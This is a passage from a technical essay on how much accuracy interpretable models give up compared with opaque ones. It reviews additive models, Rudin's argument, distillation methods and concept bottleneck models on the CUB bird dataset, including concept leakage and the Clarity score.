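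The survey records heart attacks that people survived and knew about. A model that identifies these cases may not predict future heart attacks well, and the accuracy lost by using a transparent model could differ for that task.

### Tables where a gap remains

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) reports a larger difference. On eight classification tables, four kinds of opaque model (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines) reached an average AUC of 0.917. A linear model reached 0.883, and an additive model with smooth curves but no pair terms reached 0.900, halfway between the linear model and the opaque ones.

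The remaining gap of 0.017 is 17 times the gap in the heart-attack survey. The additive model ranks 10% of pairs wrongly, about a fifth more than the 8.3% average for the four opaque models. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because the comparison uses that average rather than the best opaque model for each table.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between columns, which a sum of one-column curves can't express. That is plausible, but they did not fit a model with pair terms, so we don't know how much of the gap an EBM would close. Three of the eight tables concern health (breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease), and the others concern wine, spam, speech sounds and the biodegradability of chemicals. The tables have between 270 and 5,404 rows, compared with hundreds of thousands in the heart-attack survey.

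None of the eight is a credit table. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a well-known set of German loan records because more than 60% of its columns, once encoded for a model, take only two values. A curve over a two-valued column is just two points, which a single weight can fit equally well. So on a credit table with mostly yes/no columns, an additive model without pairwise terms can improve little on logistic regression, and any remaining accuracy lost to the model's form must come from interactions.

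Some organisations prefer to keep the opaque model and explain it with curves afterwards. SHAP, a popular method, divides each prediction into contributions from the columns, which an analyst can average into one curve per column. Selbæk and Hammer used the sum of such curves as a predictor and got an AUC of 0.895, slightly below the 0.900 of the additive model that they had fitted directly to the outcomes. The curves therefore give a reader an account of the opaque model that is no more accurate than an additive model, while the decisions still depend partly on what the curves leave out.

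*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of interpretable models. It tested them on 216 tables but included no opaque baseline such as XGBoost, so it can't show how much accuracy is usually lost by choosing an interpretable model. The paper counts sixteen methods, nine for predicting a quantity and seven for predicting a class, but only twelve are distinct because several serve both purposes.

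The comparison measures how much accuracy depends on which interpretable model is used, and the choice made a large difference on the 137 tables with a numerical outcome. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did best, while linear models were near the bottom. A lender or hospital that equates "interpretable" with "linear" may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model for this type of problem.

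On the 79 tables with a yes/no outcome, EBMs had only a slight advantage. The scores of most methods overlapped heavily, but naive Bayes, which treats the columns as independent within each class, did poorly on most tables. Billa and colleagues also tried to use a table's properties, such as its size and the overlap between classes, to predict which method would score best. This worked for numerical outcomes but not for classes, so it seems necessary to try several methods on a credit or diagnosis problem.

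The usual algorithm for building a decision tree picks one split at a time. One of the classification methods instead searches for a small tree that is provably optimal, but it didn't stand out from the rest. This suggests that poor choice of splits was not the main limit on small trees in most of these tables, although the best tree on the training data may not be the best on new cases.

### Rudin's claim

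Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that accurate interpretable models usually exist and that people seldom look for them. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) write that most well-tuned methods perform about equally when the columns have inherent meaning, such as age or blood pressure. They add that it is very often possible to build an interpretable model about as accurate as the best opaque one, and conclude that people should always aim for such a model for high-stakes decisions.

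They argue, in part, that small differences in test scores mean little. Tuning a method can change its score more than switching to another method, and the people a model is used on after deployment often differ from those in the training data. They also think that better data or knowledge of the field can help much more than a different algorithm, which fits what happened with the columns in the heart-attack survey.

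One of Rudin and Carlson's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It uses up to 137 factors, which staff enter by hand. Rudin and Carlson maintain that much simpler models are just as accurate, and they show a small decision tree that uses only age, the number of prior crimes and any juvenile record.

Another is 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in intensive care. An algorithm chose both its six items and the points for each. Brief rhythmic discharges on a brain recording count for two points, and the other five items, such as an earlier seizure, count for one each. The estimated risk for a patient with s points is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s)), so a patient with only these discharges and an earlier seizure has three points and a risk of 50%. A doctor can work out the risk at the bedside from a small printed table, which makes the score simulatable,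 unlike a large EBM.

Rudin's best-known evidence on credit comes from a 2018 competition in which FICO released records of applicants for home-equity credit lines. Her team entered a two-layer additive model. The first layer combines related columns into a few sub-scores, and the second combines those into an estimate of default risk. The team reported that the model's accuracy was close to that of the opaque models they tried on the same records. This is one dataset with a couple of dozen columns that FICO had already prepared, so the result supports the claim for conventional credit records but not for lenders that use raw transactions.

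Much of the disagreement over Rudin's claim is about how to read the word "approximately", which corresponds to the margin in Fazelpour's argument. If the margin is 0.005 in AUC, the heart-attack survey supports her claim even for logistic regression, but the average over Selbæk and Hammer's eight tables does not support it for additive models without pairs. If the margin is 0.02, both results support it. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin's claim seems right as a default for tables, as long as someone checks it against a strong opaque model each time.

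Even when a good interpretable model exists, it can also be hard to find, as Rudin and Carlson acknowledge. If a score must have few items and whole-number points, the algorithm can't adjust weights smoothly and has to search among separate combinations, which is much harder. Interpretability then takes more computing time and expertise instead of reducing accuracy. Billa and colleagues similarly found that methods that optimised for small models took considerably longer to train.

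The claim is weaker for images, sound and text. Rudin and Carlson limit their claim of equal performance to data whose columns have inherent meaning, and exclude raw pixels and sound recordings. They acknowledge that neural networks set records on image and language benchmarks, and recommend trying one when the data are raw or when methods differ widely in accuracy. A single pixel carries almost no information about what a picture shows, and shifting the picture slightly changes nearly every pixel's value. A weighted sum of pixels is easy to write down but not useful for most photographs.

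They still think interpretable networks for images are possible, and they describe one that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A reader can look at the matched parts, but a network computes the similarity between them, so the decision uses features that the reader cannot recompute.

### Turning photographs into a table

Networks can also convert photographs into a table by filling in named columns for each one. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2023), in *Human-interpretable and deep features for image privacy classification*, tried this on 6,288 photographs that people had labelled private or public. They chose eight features after studying why people disagree about such labels. Five are ratings of how likely the image is to contain adult, racy, violent, medical or spoofed content. The others are the number of people, the probability that anyone is present and the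 probability that the scene is outdoors.

They trained logistic regression on these eight features and, separately, on several longer lists. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on private images and accuracy on public images. F1 accounts for both missed private images and public images labeled private.

| Input to logistic regression | Balanced accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chosen features | 80.96 | 66.54 |
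| Scores for 365 named kinds of place | 73.01 | 56.41 |
| ResNet18 embedding, 512 numbers | 78.99 | 63.97 |
| ResNet50 embedding, 2,048 numbers | 81.37 | 66.99 |
| ResNet101 embedding, 2,048 numbers | 81.51 | 67.46 |

The eight features beat the smallest embedding but not the two larger ones, so the abstract's claim that they improve on much higher-dimensional deep features holds for only some of the networks. It is still impressive that eight well-chosen features come within about half a percentage point of 2,048 deep ones. The comparison with the 365 place scores is also useful because those scores are named too, and it shows that having many named features didn't help when they were the wrong ones for the task.

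The embeddings are a weak baseline because they came from networks trained on general image collections. When Baranouskaya and Cavallaro trained ResNet101 further on the privacy labels, its F1 rose to 74.14%. Logistic regression on the eight features scores 7.6 points lower than this, and 0.9 points lower than the linear probe on the original ResNet101. Adding the eight features to embeddings from the general-purpose networks, with a small neural network as the classifier, raised performance by about one point. Adding them to the fully retrained network did not help, presumably because it had already learned similar cues.

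Google's image-screening service produced the five content ratings, and two other neural networks produced the rest. As with concept scores, a person can therefore check these features against the photograph but can't recompute them. However, each content rating has only five levels, so it can carry little information beyond what its name describes. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro thus avoided much of the leakage problem, but lost substantial accuracy compared with a network trained for the task.

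### Learning from an opaque model with the same columns

When a readable model of a table isn't accurate enough, an opaque model (the teacher) can help train it (the student). Here both use the same columns, unlike in later cases where the teacher has richer features. In ordinary distillation, the teacher's predictions are less noisy than single outcomes and can help the student find better weights or splits, but a student restricted to one weighted sum still can't do better than the best weighted sum.

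*Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProfWeight, which uses a deep teacher network to weight the training examples for a simple model. The method first trains the teacher and attaches a linear probe to each of several layers. For each training example, it averages the probabilities that the probes give to the correct class, leaving out layers whose probes are too inaccurate. It then trains the simple model with these averages as weights.

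Suppose three probes assign the correct class probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for one example and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for another. The weights are 0.73 and 0.20, so the first example counts more than three times as much. This weighting is meant to keep a small model from using its few splits or parameters on examples that are difficult even for a deep network.

ProfWeight reportedly raised a decision tree's accuracy on a manufacturing dataset from about 74% to over 87%. If the tree's permitted size stayed the same, the whole gain came from reducing finite-data and search error, so a much better tree of the same form existed and the usual algorithm had missed it. This can happen because the algorithm chooses one split at a time, and an early mistake affects everything below it. But this is one dataset, and a gain this large probably reflects how badly ordinary training did there as much as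 how good the method is. ProfWeight does have the advantage that the deployed model is an ordinary decision tree, so the network is no longer needed after training.

### A separate linear model for each case

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, avoid the limits of a single weighted sum by fitting a new one for every case. A curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so a linear model can be accurate near one case even when no linear model fits the whole table. The difficulty is deciding which training cases are near. Craig and colleagues count two cases as near if the teacher predicts similar outcomes for them.

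Their main example is predicting the fuel economy of cars from eight features, such as weight, model year and number of cylinders. The three-step method uses TabPFN, another pretrained network for tables, as the teacher and a lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, as the student.

1. It divides the lasso's error by the teacher's, using training cars held out from each fit. Here the ratio is 12.81 / 6.31 = 2.03. If the ratio were 1 or less, the method would use a single lasso for all cars.
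2. For a new car, it weights each training car by exp(−d), where d is the squared difference between the teacher's predictions for the two cars, divided by the variance of its predictions. A training car whose prediction is one standard deviation away gets 37% of the weight of an exact match, and one that is two away gets about 2%.
3. It fits a lasso to the weighted training cars plus one invented row, which consists of the new car's features with the teacher's prediction as the answer. The invented row pulls the linear model towards that prediction.

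For a typical new car, the invented row has about a sixth of the total weight of the 235 training cars. Its weight is the error ratio divided by the square root of the effective number of neighbours, which here is 2.03 / √141 = 0.17.

The mean squared error on test cars was 10.81 for the single lasso, 5.25 for TabPFN and 5.59 for local distillation, so local distillation recovered 94% of TabPFN's advantage over the lasso. It beat the single lasso on all 17 tables with numerical outcomes and recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's advantage, ranging from 72% to 104%.

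These percentages resemble a recovered share, but the method doesn't meet a strict transparency constraint. The teacher has to make a prediction for every new case before the linear model exists, so the opaque model is still in use after deployment. Part of the accuracy also comes from giving the student the teacher's prediction through the invented row. If that row had almost all the weight, the linear model would reproduce the teacher's prediction with whatever coefficients happened to fit it. The actual method is far from that extreme, and Craig and colleagues found that weighting the neighbours and adding the invented row worked better together than either did alone.

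The reader gets a short list of coefficients for each case. For one car with a predicted 23.7 miles per gallon (the true figure was 23.9), the largest were −5.11 for weight and +2.28 for model year, each per standard deviation of the feature. Craig and colleagues also refitted each model 100 times with small random changes and reported how often each feature stayed in the model. Weight stayed in every time but horsepower in only 70% of the refits, so a reader would know not to rely on horsepower.

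Comparing the lists can reveal patterns that a single linear model misses. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient, and the single lasso had given it no weight. In a study of gene activity in breast tumours, the lists separated patients into groups whose models used different genes. Those lists were long, though, with 94 genes in the median patient's model, and only about 15 of those genes appeared in more than 90% of the refits.

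The weights are less suited to "what if" questions. If the car above were one standard deviation heavier, its own linear model would predict 5.11 fewer miles per gallon. But a heavier car would get a different prediction from the teacher, then different neighbours and a different linear model, so the system's prediction could differ from that figure. Similarly, a loan applicant who used the weights on their own case to work out how much more income would have changed the result could get a wrong answer. With an EBM, anyone can read the exact answer from the income curve and its pair grids.

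Choosing neighbours by predicted outcome can also distort the weights. If all the neighbours had the same fuel economy, no feature would appear to affect it. The neighbourhoods in the car example are wide enough to avoid severe distortion, but the weights describe differences among cars with similar predictions, not the effect of a feature across all cars.

A lender couldn't publish such a model in advance either, because it has no single rule. Two applicants would each receive a list of weights, and the same late payment might count for more in one list than in the other. Each list could be a reasonable account of its own case, but the applicants could still fairly ask why the lists differ. The difference comes from the teacher's predictions, which neither applicant can check.

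The study compares against linear models, the teachers and two older local methods, but not an EBM. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs did much better than linear models on tables with numerical outcomes, so a single EBM might have closed much of the same gap. It would make sense to try one before accepting a different model for every case.

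## Bird species recognition from named attributes

A photograph of a bird doesn't come with values for named attributes such as beak shape and wing colour, so a network has to predict them first. The accuracy of any later decision depends heavily on those predictions. Most of the evidence comes from CUB-200-2011, the collection of bird photographs used in several of the earlier experiments.

CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one paid online worker marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated how certain they were of each answer on a four-point scale. The dataset also includes the positions of 15 body parts.

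Most work on concept bottleneck models uses a simplified version of the attribute labels from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Because the workers' answers were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph was labeled "black wings". All photographs of a species therefore have the same labels, whatever each one shows. Koh and colleagues then dropped attributes that applied to too few species, leaving 112.

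### The original concept bottleneck model

In the bird model, a concept network computes the 112 concept scores, and the species classifier, a single linear layer, combines them into a total for each of the 200 species. Once trained, the model takes only the photograph as input.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training it. Independent training fits the species classifier to the true attribute labels, so it first meets the network's imperfect scores after training. Sequential training fits the concept network first and then fits the species classifier to its scores. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

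species loss + λ × concept loss,

where each loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels. For the birds, λ was 0.01, so the concepts had little weight.

| Model | Species accuracy (%) | Attribute labels matched (%) | Cost against the standard network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0 | 96.6 | 6.5 |
| Sequential | 75.7 | 96.6 | 6.8 |
| Joint | 80.1 | 96.9 | 2.4 |
| Standard network | 82.5 | | |
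| Standard network, attributes as an extra training task | 83.8 | | |

The network in the last row learned to predict the attributes during training but didn't have to base its classifications on them. It was the most accurate, 3.7 points above the joint model. Even so, an interpretable decision seems well worth a loss of two to four points.

On knee X-rays, the constraint did not reduce accuracy. The concepts were ten signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs, that radiologists use to assign the grade, so they can leave out little of the information needed to predict it. The joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the standard network.

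Using named attributes also improved accuracy when the photographs' backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 37.3% right and the joint model 51.8%. The background is less useful for predicting wing colour than for predicting species, because a given wing colour occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds.

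### Correcting the concepts

A person who disagrees with a concept score can replace it, and the species classifier then recomputes its answer. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who supplied the true values for a whole group of concepts, such as all the wing colours, whenever that part was visible. Accuracy rose substantially only after several groups had been corrected, and it rose more for the independent model than for the joint one. The independent model's species classifier had been trained on true concept values, the same kind of input that a correction supplies.

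The simulated corrections on the birds are too favourable because they used species-level labels. Each species has its own combination of 112 labels, so every correction supplied part of the combination that identifies the right species. Koh and colleagues call the results optimistic because they depend on experts making no mistakes and on birds of the same species never differing.

### How a score for "curved beak" can carry the species

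Suppose a classifier has to distinguish three equally common species using one concept, "curved beak". Ibises and curlews have curved beaks, and sparrows don't. Given only the correct concept label, the classifier can recognise every sparrow but has to guess between ibis and curlew, so it is right at most two thirds of the time.

Suppose a network scores the concept from 0 to 1, with sparrows at 0.05, ibises at 0.75 and curlews at 0.95. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the network's concept accuracy is 100%. A linear classifier can compute the totals below from the score s and pick the class with the highest total.

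| Photograph | Score s | Sparrow total: 0 | Ibis total: 10s − 5 | Curlew total: 20s − 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.05 | **0** | −4.5 | −12.5 |
| Ibis | 0.75 | 0 | **2.5** | 1.5 |
| Curlew | 0.95 | 0 | 4.5 | **5.5** |

The classifier now identifies every bird correctly. Beak shape can't explain this, because an ibis and a curlew have the same true label for "curved beak". The network has recognised the species some other way, perhaps from the plumage, and the classifier can tell the two apart by whether the "curved beak" score is 0.75 or 0.95.

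Joint training rewards leakage. With the usual logarithmic loss, scoring an ibis at 0.75 instead of 0.95 on the beak concept adds 0.24 to the concept loss, or 0.0024 after multiplying by λ = 0.01. If ibises and curlews had the same score, the species loss would be at least 0.69 for each of these birds, and separate scores can remove nearly all of it. Sequential training doesn't reward leakage, but it can still happen. For example, if ibis beaks are harder to see, their scores will be lower, and the species classifier can use the difference.

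Leakage can also make an accurate correction harmful. Suppose someone looks at the ibis, confirms that its beak is curved and sets the score to 1. The totals become 0, 5 and 6.5, and the model switches from the right answer to "curlew".

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity carries about another. A concept leaks if its score carries more information about the class than the concept's true label does. In the example, the true label carries 0.92 bits about the species and the score carries 1.58, so 0.67 bits leak. Researchers can only estimate these amounts for real networks, so *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses artificial data in which the experimenter controls the amount of leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues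 (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, also treat leakage in terms of information.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the leak in the three-bird example but doesn't solve the problem on CUB. A network could recognise a species from its head and output all 112 labels for that species, including leg colour when the bird's legs are hidden under water. Every rounded score would match its label, and together the scores would identify the species.

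### What the attributes can support

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested whether the attributes can explain the accuracy of these models. They first compared the species-level labels with what workers had marked on each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers workers were sure of raised agreement to just 84%, so careless guessing isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

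The bird's pose or a branch hides some attributes. The majority vote also erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females, and some workers marked parts that the photograph doesn't show. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, a worker had marked an attribute as present when its species-level label was "absent".

A network whose predictions exactly matched what the workers saw would therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time. The joint bottleneck model that Saralajew and colleagues trained matched them 95% of the time, but matched the labels for individual photographs only 81%. High concept accuracy on this benchmark thus suggests that the network predicts what is typical of the species, and is poor evidence that it detects each attribute in the photograph.

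They then trained logistic regression, a small neural network and XGBoost to name the species without the photographs, using only the workers' answers for the same 112 attributes. The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy. Guessing would score 0.5%, and reported accuracies for widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%.

Saralajew and colleagues warn against treating 37.5% as an upper bound. Each set of answers comes from one worker and contains errors. A network may also measure how curved a beak is, which is legitimate evidence about the concept, whereas the worker could only answer yes or no. The training set has only about 24 photographs per species, so more data might raise the figure. They therefore use 37.5% as the middle of a rough range for a model that relies on the attributes alone. A model with 75% accuracy isn't necessarily using information unrelated to the attributes,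 but its extra accuracy needs an explanation.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A model's species prediction might use information that its concept scores don't contain. To check, Saralajew and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each model's concept scores and compared its accuracy with the model's own. With species-level labels, the joint bottleneck model scored 72.6% and the new classifier 69.0%, though they caution that differences in training may explain part of this gap. A concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score, reached 76.9%, compared with 69.7% for the classifier trained on its scores. With labels for individual photographs, the embedding model's gap widened to 15 points, and the lists of numbers contained the information missing from the scores.

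The scores alone provided most of the accuracy. With species-level labels, rounding the scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The concept embedding model's rounded scores differed from the nearest species' labels on about 4 of 112 attributes, and choosing that species gave 70.5% accuracy.

Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the photograph each score could depend on, to find out how the species information got into the scores. An ordinary ResNet50 can use most or all of the image, while BagNet, a network built to work on small patches, computes each score from one square of fixed size. The researchers trained every version to predict only the attributes, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores.

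| Area behind each score, in a 224 × 224 image | Attribute labels matched (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Using 33-pixel patches instead of the whole image lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Much of the species information in the scores therefore came from outside any one patch. With still smaller patches, the network could no longer recognise shapes and patterns, so those results are less informative about leakage.

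Adding the species loss back to the 33-pixel version raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. As in the ibis example, but on a larger scale, the scores became more useful for identifying the species while describing the bird less accurately.

The length of the network's internal feature vector is another possible route. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a concept score is the product of this length, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine measures how well the image fits the concept, but a long feature vector can push many scores to their limits at once. In a separate test, fixing both lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% while concept accuracy hardly changed. The patch experiments had already fixed the lengths, so they don't show how much this route matters there.

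The fall from 72% to 43% measures leakage only roughly, because BagNet differs from ResNet50 in more than patch size. Saralajew and colleagues say that the experiment can't divide the accuracy exactly among causes. The closeness of 43% to the 37.5% reference is also partly coincidence, since the 43% comes from species-level labels and the 37.5% from individual photographs. When trained on the labels for individual photographs, the same patch model supported an accuracy of only 25%.

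### Whether the scores depend on the named part

Each BagNet score comes from a known image patch, so researchers can check whether a wing score comes from the wing. Saralajew and colleagues counted a score as correctly placed if its strongest patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right body part.

| Part that the concept describes | Correctly placed, species-level labels (%) | Correctly placed, labels for each photograph (%) |
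|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With species-level labels, the network often used the head to predict the colour of the body, wings or tail. The head is a good clue to the species, and under these labels the species determines every attribute. Labelling photographs individually reduced this reliance on the head, but the network still rarely based its scores for tails and legs on those parts of the image.

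Earlier work had found similar behaviour in ordinary bottleneck models. According to Saralajew and colleagues, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gives examples where the score for leg colour or wing pattern depended on the whole bird.

In a second test, which works for any network, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. The concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when the blur covered a random area. Yet the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so someone reading the concept scores would have had little sign that the answer had changed.

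The patch model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than with a random blur. The scores did depend on local evidence, but often from the wrong place. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of concepts for those parts by only 0.135.

The audit didn't test human corrections directly. Still, if a "wing colour" score depends on the head, a person who checks the wing and corrects the score changes a number that the species classifier uses as evidence about the head.

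### What this does to the accuracy cost

Using named attributes lowers accuracy on CUB by 2.4 points in Koh and colleagues' joint model, but this estimate holds only if the model really bases its predictions on the attributes. Replacing the model's 80.1% accuracy with the 37.5% that the workers' answers support raises the loss to 45 points.

Neither number measures the true accuracy loss. The first is probably much too low, because the scores in such models contain a lot of information that their names don't describe. The second is based on a checklist filled in by one paid worker, and an experienced birder would presumably fill it in better. Nobody has yet measured the accuracy of the best possible model on CUB whose scores depend only on the parts they name. Until someone does, a small reported loss on this benchmark may simply mean that the model didn't meet that constraint.

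The recovered share has the same weakness. If we treat the independent model as the ordinary constrained model and joint training as the method meant to improve it, the rise in accuracy from 76.0% to 80.1% recovers 63% of the 6.5-point accuracy loss. But joint training also rewards leakage most directly, so some of that 63%, possibly all of it, may come from an unnoticed relaxation of the constraint.

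### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers have been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" isn't on its list. People rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability, so he concludes that a practical model needs some way to use the missing information.

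He calls leakage benign if the model's internal numbers both retain the class information that the named concepts lack and keep each concept's contribution separate, so that correcting a concept changes nothing else. To encourage this, he adds to the training loss the species loss computed with every concept score replaced by its true value. Once the true concepts are supplied, the other numbers are useful only for what the concepts leave out.

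One test used a version of CUB with only 22 named concepts. It compared an independent bottleneck, which used only the concept scores, with a model that also had 500 unnamed numbers. The model with the unnamed numbers reached 73.3% species accuracy and the bottleneck reached 47.6%, with almost the same concept accuracy. Correcting concepts improved both models. For a given species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the bottleneck. When the larger model was trained without the extra loss term, the overlap with the bottleneck was only 2.0.

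This is good evidence that unnamed information needn't make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that the model is as interpretable as the strict one, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model's predictions can't be fully explained either if its list is incomplete. That seems to confuse explaining how two species differ with explaining how the model reached its prediction. If the clue that distinguishes two gulls isn't on the strict model's list, a reader can't learn it from the model, but can still see exactly which scores led the model to mistake one for the other. A reader can't see this in the model with 500 unnamed numbers, so it fails a transparency constraint even if it is the more useful tool.

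His comparison also shows a 26-point accuracy loss from a strict bottleneck when the concept list is short, and the true loss may be larger. The strict model reached 47.6% with 22 concepts, more than the 37.5% that classifiers reached using the workers' answers on 112. If he used the usual species-level labels, the supposedly leak-free model could also have been identifying species and outputting their typical attributes.

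Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but they want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before anyone credits it to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage also has a practical danger. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in leading concept-based models when people correct concepts on inputs unlike the training data. Leaked information that helps on familiar photographs can be wrong on unfamiliar ones, and correcting the named concepts doesn't remove it.

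### Clarity

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a score that penalises models for using the wrong concepts. It combines species accuracy A with two properties of the concepts that a model switches on for each photograph. Sparsity S is the share of concepts left off, and precision P is the share of switched-on concepts that workers had marked as present. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three,

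Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A),

which is low whenever any one of them is low. With S = 0.95, A = 0.80 and P = 0.15, the ordinary average is 0.63 but Clarity is only 0.33.

They used all 312 attributes, with labels for individual photographs. For some models, they trained an attribute predictor on those labels. For others, they used no attribute labels and instead measured the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the photograph and the attribute's name. A learned filter then selected which attributes to switch on.

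| Model | Species accuracy (%) | Attributes switched on | Precision (%) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity, most accurate filter | 83.2 | about 51 | 15.3 | 0.33 |
| CLIP similarity, sparser filter | 76.4 | about 14 | 18.2 | 0.38 |
| Attribute predictor, sparser filter | 77.5 | about 11 | 53.8 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary bottleneck model | 61.7 | about 20 | 65.3 | 0.63 |

The most accurate model switched on about 51 attributes per photograph, of which about 8 were right. CLIP's similarities were nearly useless for detecting these attributes, with an AUC of 0.57 at best. The model could still name the species because its filter reads the photograph's embedding and learns from the species labels alone. The choice of which attributes to switch on can therefore work as a code for the species, whatever the attributes are called. (Random words in place of concepts can give high accuracy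 too.)

The percentage of attribute labels a model matches hides this problem. The model in the first row matched 78.5% of them because most attributes are absent from most birds. Workers marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes as present in two photographs that Panousis and Marcos show, so answering "absent" every time would match about 90% of the labels for each photograph.

The ordinary bottleneck model had the highest precision in the table and the lowest species accuracy, as one would expect if the other models got some of their accuracy from misused concepts. Its Clarity may be higher than the 0.63 that Panousis and Marcos list. Their formula gives 0.71 for the accuracy, sparsity and precision they report, which is close to the best model's score.

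In a user study, 50 people saw only the switched-on concepts and judged whether the model had classified the photograph correctly. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity, 0.94 with its precision and −0.47 with its accuracy. These correlations are across models, and judging by the reported p-values there were apparently only eight, so Clarity's small advantage over precision means little. The negative correlation with accuracy is more interesting, because more accurate models tended to give explanations that people trusted less.

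Clarity detects concepts that are wrong for the photograph, but it misses cases where the network infers a correct concept from the wrong evidence. If a network recognises a crow by its head and then activates "black wings", the concept counts as correct when precision is calculated. Localization and occlusion tests are still necessary to detect these cases.

### Caption bottleneck models

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of attributes with ordinary sentences. Qwen3-VL, a ready-made model that handles images and text, writes five descriptions of each photograph, following instructions to cover features such as colour, shape and markings. A program deletes the names of species and larger groups from the descriptions. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, then learns to predict the species from the text alone, and the system averages its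 results over the five descriptions.

The text classifier reached 76.9% on CUB using captions. That is about 10 points below both the best concept-based model in the same comparison, which works from image features and scored 86.7%, and the dense ResNet-50 of Norrenbrock and colleagues, which scored 86.6%. Captions can describe far more than 112 yes/no answers, so less information would be missing from the features. That may be why captions do so much better than the workers' answers, which gave 37.5%, although the text classifier is also far more powerful than the classifiers in that test.

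Cagliyan and colleagues also edited the captions for the 20 species that the system misclassified most often, adding one phrase that it strongly associated with the correct species. Accuracy on those birds rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, so the text clearly affects the answer. But the researchers chose the phrase by looking up the correct species, so the gain doesn't show how much accuracy would improve if a user corrected the captions from the photographs.

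The design prevents two kinds of leakage, because the classifier never receives the image and the species loss never changes the captioning model. Cagliyan and colleagues call it free of leakage by construction, but Qwen3-VL may recognise a common bird and describe what is typical of the species, including parts that the photograph doesn't show. Deleting the species name wouldn't remove that description, so the captions could have the same problem as species-level labels. Cagliyan and colleagues don't report a test that blurs a wing and checks whether the caption still mentions it.

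A person can read the captions and compare each sentence with the photograph. However, a language model with many millions of weights predicts the species from the captions, so nobody could work through the decision by hand. Caption bottleneck models therefore have interpretable inputs but do not meet a strict transparency constraint, and their 10-point loss in accuracy does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by meeting it.

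## Models that let some unnamed features through

A concept bottleneck model loses accuracy when its list of concepts leaves out something that matters for the class. Some designs reduce this loss with a side channel, which gives the classifier unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores. Others use a readable rule for some cases and an opaque model for the rest. Neither design meets a transparency constraint, so the accuracy they regain doesn't count towards the recovered share. But a person can still inspect part of each decision in the first design and all of some decisions in the second, which is enough for some purposes.

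### A residual next to the concepts

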